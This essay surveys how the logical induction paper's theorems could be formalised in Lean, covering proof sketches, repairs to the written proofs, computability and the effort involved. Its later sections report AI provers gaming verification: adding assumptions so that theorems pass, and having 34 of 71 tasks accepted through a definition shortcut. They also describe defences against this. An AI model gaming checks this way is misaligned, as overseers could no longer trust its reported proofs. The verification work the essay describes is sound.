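Convergence is the easiest theorem to check. Suppose the price of φ falls below p − ε infinitely often and also rises above p + ε infinitely often. The trader buys φ only below p − ε/2, sells only above p + ε/2, and always holds between 0 and 1 shares. If we value a share at p, every share it trades earns at least ε/2, so its cash after day n is at least

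(ε/2) × (number of shares traded so far) − p.

The trader's holdings keep returning to 0 and to 1, so both the number of shares it trades and its cash grow without limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least zero, so the trader exploits the market.

A Lean proof has to find rational values for p and ε, show by induction that the holdings stay between 0 and 1, and show that a sequence which keeps moving between 0 and 1 has infinite total movement. The only requirement on the deductive process is that some world is plausible on every day. The argument does not use computability, so the theorem holds for any class of traders that contains this one for every φ, p and ε.

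Non-dogmatism and the coherence of the limiting beliefs have similar proofs. For coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues use traders to establish three conditions: theorems have limiting price 1, refutable sentences have limiting price 0, and when φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. They then cite Gaifman's 1964 paper for the step from these conditions to a probability measure on worlds. A first formalization could prove only the three conditions and leave the measure theory for later.

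For provability induction, the direct proof given earlier suits Lean better than the route through pseudorandom sequences, because it doesn't need weightings at all. It needs only a check that reports on day n whether φ_i is settled, and the check must have two properties:

- it never reports a sentence as settled before D_n settles it;
- it eventually reports every φ_i as settled.

Lean can verify the lower bound on the trader's worth with the check as a hypothesis, and someone can supply an efficient check afterwards.

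The money argument for self-trust is much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem from a version of no expected net update that multiplies the uncertain quantity by a gradual switch. Its proof uses introspection and also preemptive learning for expected values, which depends on the lemma about return on investment. The standalone proofs of convergence, coherence, non-dogmatism, pseudorandom frequencies and provability induction fill about ten pages of the 2016 paper. The proofs behind self-trust are in the appendix, which runs from page 79 past page 127.

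### An unexploited market for any countable family

The existence proof is shorter if we ask only for a market to exist, not for a program that computes it. Traders can then use any continuous functions of the prices, provided that each trades finitely many sentences a day, and the deductive process can be uncomputable. TradingFirm's infinite sum over budgets still converges to a continuous function, because a continuous function on the cube of price lists is bounded and the weights have a finite sum.

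Here is a version for traders whose formulas are features, using the definitions sketched earlier:

```lean
def Feature.upTo (n : ℕ) : Feature α → Prop
  | .price _ i => i ≤ n
  | .const _   => True
  | .add x y   => upTo n x ∧ upTo n y
  | .mul x y   => upTo n x ∧ upTo n y
  | .sup x y   => upTo n x ∧ upTo n y
  | .safeInv x => upTo n x

theorem exists_unexploited (C : Set (Trader α)) (hC : C.Countable)
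    (hT : ∀ T ∈ C, ∀ n, ∀ t ∈ T n, t.2.upTo n)
    (D : ℕ → Finset (Sentence α)) (hD : Monotone D) :
    ∃ P : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ,
      (∀ n φ, 0 ≤ P n φ ∧ P n φ ≤ 1) ∧ Criterion C D P := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `hT` requires that traders not use prices from later days, and `hD` states that the deductive process never removes a theorem. `sorry` marks where the proof should go.

The proof needs a result at least as strong as Brouwer's theorem. If a trader buys g(V) − V shares at prices V, the only prices at which it can't gain in any world are the fixed points of the map g. Proving that every continuous trading rule has such prices would therefore also prove Brouwer's theorem.

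Isabelle's analysis library already contains Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A Lean project could prove what it needs from Sperner's lemma, a counting result about coloured triangulations. The lemma gives points that a continuous map moves by an arbitrarily small distance, which is enough for MarketMaker because the trader may gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

### Two repairs to the written proof

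Lean would reject two steps in the 2016 paper's construction as written. Both are easy to repair, and the theorem still holds.

One is a sign error in part 3 of the lemma about Budgeter, which states that if a trader exploits the market, so does its budgeted version for some budget b. The proof takes an integer b strictly below every plausible value of the trader's worth and uses it as the budget. If the trader's worth can fall to −$4.50, that integer is −5 or lower, but a budget has to be positive. The proof should instead choose a positive b such that the trader's worth always stays above −b, such as b = 5 in this example.

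The other step turns the infinite sum in TradingFirm into a finite formula. Garrabrant and colleagues replace every version of a trader whose budget exceeds a large number C with the original trader. They justify this by part 1 of the Budgeter lemma, which states that a trader and its budgeted version make the same trade if the trader never reaches its limit. However, part 1 compares the two trades only at the market's actual prices, and formulas that agree at those prices may disagree at others. TradingFirm must output its formula before MarketMaker chooses the day's prices, so the replacement requires the two formulas to agree at every possible price list.

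The bound C is strong enough to guarantee this, because it exceeds the total size of the trader's trades at all possible prices. We only need to state part 1 more generally. Let V be any price list for day n, and suppose that:

- on every earlier day, the trader's worth was above −b in all the worlds plausible on that day;
- if today's prices were V, its worth after today's trade would be above −b in all the worlds plausible today.

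Then the trader and its budgeted version make the same trade at V. The old proof still works. In each plausible world, today's loss at V is less than the money the trader has left, so Budgeter multiplies the trade by 1.

In Lean, the theorem must conclude that the two formulas have the same value, not that they are the same formula, because features are pieces of syntax and the budgeted formula contains an extra factor even when that factor always equals 1.

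The proof of the Budgeter lemma also relies on `hD` without stating it. Budgeter divides by the money the trader has left in each world that is plausible today. Yesterday's check guarantees that this amount is positive, but only for worlds that were plausible yesterday. Today's plausible worlds are all among them because theorems never drop out.

Outside the construction, the proof about pseudorandom sequences has a wording error. It shows that a certain sum is infinite, then concludes that the sum "must instead be bounded". Most readers will correct this without noticing, and the formal statement only has to say "infinite".

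### From a market to a program

The next step is to prove that LIA is computable. The theorem has to state that a recursive function, or a Turing machine, returns the price of φ on day n. Writing LIA as a Lean function that runs does not prove this, because being able to run a function is a fact about Lean rather than a theorem inside it.

Proving in Lean that the logical induction algorithm is computable requires encoding sentences, features and price lists as numbers and showing that each operation on them is computable, including adding and comparing fractions. Checking whether a truth assignment is plausible involves finitely many cases, as does checking how much a trade can gain at a given price list. MarketMaker's search through price lists has no limit fixed in advance, so the Lean proof also needs the earlier result that the search always ends.

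TradingFirm also has to run programs that may never stop, and cut them off after a set number of steps. Mathlib's theory of recursive functions includes an evaluator that stops at a chosen limit, and a proof that this evaluator is primitive recursive. The limit does not count Turing machine steps, so it can't directly replace a polynomial time bound. The primitive recursive traders are a good family to start with because their programs always stop.

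### Polynomial time, one trader at a time

In paper proofs, the claim that a trader runs in polynomial time usually takes a single clause. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the traders for coherence can write their orders in O(log n) steps, roughly the time needed to write the day number n. The trader for non-dogmatism needs O(n³ log n) steps. For provability induction, the check for settled sentences takes O(n²) steps, because it examines up to n earlier days and spends at most n steps on each.

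In a proof assistant, each of these clauses becomes a theorem about a particular program. In Lean, Complexitylib's proof of Cobham's theorem should make these theorems easier to prove. Isabelle's users have done more work directly with Turing machines. Frank Balbach's 2023 Isabelle proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, a basic result about NP-complete problems, constructs many polynomial-time Turing machines and bounds their running times.

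With the abstract class of traders from the last section, we only have to prove its few closure properties for polynomial time to get convergence and provability induction for the original criterion. Self-trust depends more heavily on the property that lets one trader combine a sequence of others, because the return-on-investment lemma uses such a trader.

### Prices inside arithmetic

The self-trust and introspection theorems also need sentences about prices. Lean already has much of the logic for this. The Formalized Formal Logic project's library, *Foundation*, has proofs of the diagonal lemma, the standard facts about how arithmetic describes its own proofs, and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It also covers first-order logic's completeness theorem, as well as provability logic, which is useful for FairBot and other arguments from Löb's theorem. In Isabelle, Lawrence Paulson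 has proved both incompleteness theorems, the second for a theory of finite sets instead of numbers.

The self-trust theorem doesn't use the incompleteness theorems, but it needs Γ to prove the correct price of each sentence on each day and to refute every other price. The representation theorem in the Formalized Formal Logic book gives only half of this. It states that, for any set whose members a program can list, a suitable theory proves a certain formula for exactly the members of the set. If φ costs 70 cents on day 5, the theory therefore proves "φ costs 70 cents on day 5" and does not prove "φ costs 30 cents on day 5", but it need not refute the second sentence, as introspection requires. The usual remedy is a formula expressing that some record of a computation gives the price, and that no smaller record gives a different one.

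The book's theorem also assumes that the theory proves no false claim that a program halts. The 2016 paper assumes only that Γ can represent computable functions, which implies that Γ is consistent. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" satisfies the paper's assumption but not the book's.

Sentence length causes another problem. Arithmetic refers to φ by a code number, and many formal systems write the number n as 1 + 1 + … + 1 with n ones. If φ contains such a numeral for n, its code number is at least about 2ⁿ in the usual codings. Writing that code number as a sum of ones would take exponentially many symbols, so no polynomial-time program could write the sentence "φ costs less than 80 cents on day n".

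We can express the self-referential sentences χ_n with a single formula χ(x), where x is the day. The formula's code number stays the same, and only the numeral for n grows. The diagonal lemma in the book produces a single sentence, so it would have to be extended to formulas with a variable. Other sentences need shorter names. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a Lean formalisation of programs that reason about each other's proofs, names each program by a short term. The same method could name sentences here, with a term for "φ and ψ" built from the terms for φ and ψ.

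A formalization can prove self-trust before solving any of these problems. We add an atom for every claim "this feature has a value above r in this market", and have the deductive process confirm or refute it at some point after the relevant day. D_n depends on earlier prices, and the prices on day n depend on D_n, so we can construct the two together one day at a time. The sentence χ_n becomes an atom that the process confirms or refutes on day n + 1, depending on whether the price of χ_n on day n was below 80 cents.

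The arguments about money then need only a process that eventually reports every price correctly. Arithmetic is needed only at the end, to show that the theorems of Peano arithmetic include such reports. Even if that step were slow to formalise, the rest would still be a theorem about self-trust. The table shows how all these requirements apply to three theorems.

| | Argument about money | Running time | Arithmetic |
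|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | One lower bound on the trader's cash | 3n + 2 definitions by day n | None |
| Provability induction | At most one unproved share at a time | Definitions plus checks with a deadline | None, unless the theorems themselves are about arithmetic |
| Self-trust | Return on investment, preemptive learning, expected values | One trader that copies a sequence of others | Correct reports of the market's prices |

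### Existing formalizations

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of the 2016 paper's main theorems. The closest work is by Abram Demski and Anson Berns, on when one logical inductor should trust another. They are adapting *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper about when to defer to someone else's probabilities, to logical inductors. In *what comes with cheap math*, Demski describes two months of research done mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, which he asked to verify everything in Lean.

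When Demski released the material, he had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. Instead, he had questioned the AI about whether the Lean code matched its English explanations. This had exposed large gaps several times, and he expects that more remain. He also warns that an AI can make a theorem provable by adding assumptions. Lean would accept such a proof, so the files are a useful starting point but don't yet establish any particular result about trust.

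Some of the machinery for bounded proofs also exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* lists ten definitions on which all its results depend. They include the number of symbols in a proof, a relation in arithmetic that describes what a program does, and a formula expressing that a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols. Con(k), the sentence that Γ has no proof of a contradiction in at most k symbols, is the negation of such a formula. Someone formalising a logical inductor's trust in Γ could reuse these ideas, though the relation describing programs covers players in a game and not arbitrary markets.

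### How much work it would take

AI has made long formal proofs much cheaper. Ilin reports on a project in which a person set the strategy and checked the definitions while AI agents wrote the proofs. The project took ten days in March 2026 and produced 10,445 lines of Lean with no gaps. The person wrote 229 prompts, and the agents used 2.8 billion tokens, which cost about $6,300, or roughly 60 cents a line.

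The construction of LIA and the standalone proofs together fill about twenty pages. A formal version with an abstract class of traders might need about as many lines as Ilin's project, but this is a rough guess because the number of lines per page varies a great deal between subjects. Formalizing polynomial time could easily take more work than everything else. The Rocq team that gave up on Turing machines had already written nearly twice as many lines as Ilin's whole project.

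Length alone is no longer a serious obstacle, however. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, more than a thousand times as many as Ilin's. *A log-concavity criterion for finite nonnegative linearization* (2026), an ordinary research paper, used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to develop its proofs and formalise all its theorems, and some of the Lean proofs differ from the written ones in approach. A formalisation of logical induction would also benefit from the freedom to depart from the written proofs, for example by proving provability induction directly.

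Mathlib, the supporting library, had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by June 2026, according to Lean (2026). It should already contain most of the general facts about sums and limits needed for the arguments about money.

The remaining human work is mostly checking that the AI has proved the intended theorem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents for which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. *Learn then Bet* (2026) shows a way to prevent a prover from changing the definitions. One file, the Challenge, contains the definitions and the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Another file, the Solution, contains the proof, and a program called Comparator checks that both files have the same definitions and statement. Comparator can't find an error that is already in the Challenge, so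 the small test theorems from the last section should go in that file too.

*Learn then Bet* and the log-concavity paper also allow proofs to use only Lean's three standard axioms: equivalent propositions are equal, we can choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal in the quotient. This prevents a prover from assuming the hard part as a new axiom.

Lean can contain errors. Trail of Bits found a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let Lean accept a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A test release of version 4.34 includes a fix. A kernel is the small program that makes the final check of a proof. The Lean project points out that disagreements between independently written kernels can expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. A proof about logical inductors should therefore pass a corrected version of Lean and at least one other kernel.

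### Questions to hand to a prover

The entry requirements for lean-eval, Lean's benchmark for AI provers, are a good test of whether a question is ready for an AI prover. A problem should mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, plus about a page of new ones, and preferably have a known proof on paper. Axiom Prover leads the leaderboard, with 264 of the main problems solved.

The existence theorem for countable families meets these requirements, since the definitions of the criterion fit on about a page. The convergence theorem also meets them, for a class that contains the necessary traders. Alex Appel's theorem that constant prices are exploitable is nearly as easy to state. It needs a definition of coherent prices and a sequence of atoms that the deductive process never constrains.

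Open questions are harder to prepare for machine-checking, because nobody knows the answer and a carelessly stated question may have an uninteresting answer. The table lists what several of them still need.

| Open question | What a formal statement still needs |
|---|---|
| If a market withstands all polynomial-time traders whose formulas are trees, does it also withstand those that use named variables? | A workable definition of polynomial time |
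| Can a polynomial-time market withstand all linear-time traders? | A machine model, and a limit on the time needed to compute D_n |
| Does one logical inductor come to trust another's prices if the other can also withstand traders that read the first one's prices? | Features that can use the prices of two markets, and a process that reports both |
| Is there a logical inductor for which Peano arithmetic proves that the limiting beliefs exist and behave well? | An arithmetic definition of the market and its limit |
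| Does "weak logical induction" imply the original criterion when a method works for every deductive process? | An exact definition of the weak criterion |
| When does an agent trust a successor's actions? | The payoff of a successor that the agent never runs, and a fairness condition |

The question about named variables is the closest to ready for a proof attempt. A prover could try to show that the two kinds of formula give the same criterion, or look for a market that one class of traders can exploit and the other can't. The question about two inductors can also be made precise without arithmetic if the deductive process reports both markets' prices as atoms. Its statement should include the premises given earlier.

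Asking an AI to invent the missing definition for "weak logical induction" would be risky, because it could choose one that makes the theorem trivial. The general question of how running time trades off against convergence also requires choosing whether to measure speed by the number of pricing errors, the day of the last error, or the delay after a proof arrives.

Levine poses a related problem that is precise once we choose a proof system and a coding of its sentences. Suppose the system has a proof of "if P is provable, then P" with at most k symbols. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of P, and the problem is to find the smallest general bound on its length in terms of k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would help determine how long two copies of a time-limited FairBot have to search before they cooperate. Levine suggests first writing a bounded proof search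 for two specific programs in a weak system and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.
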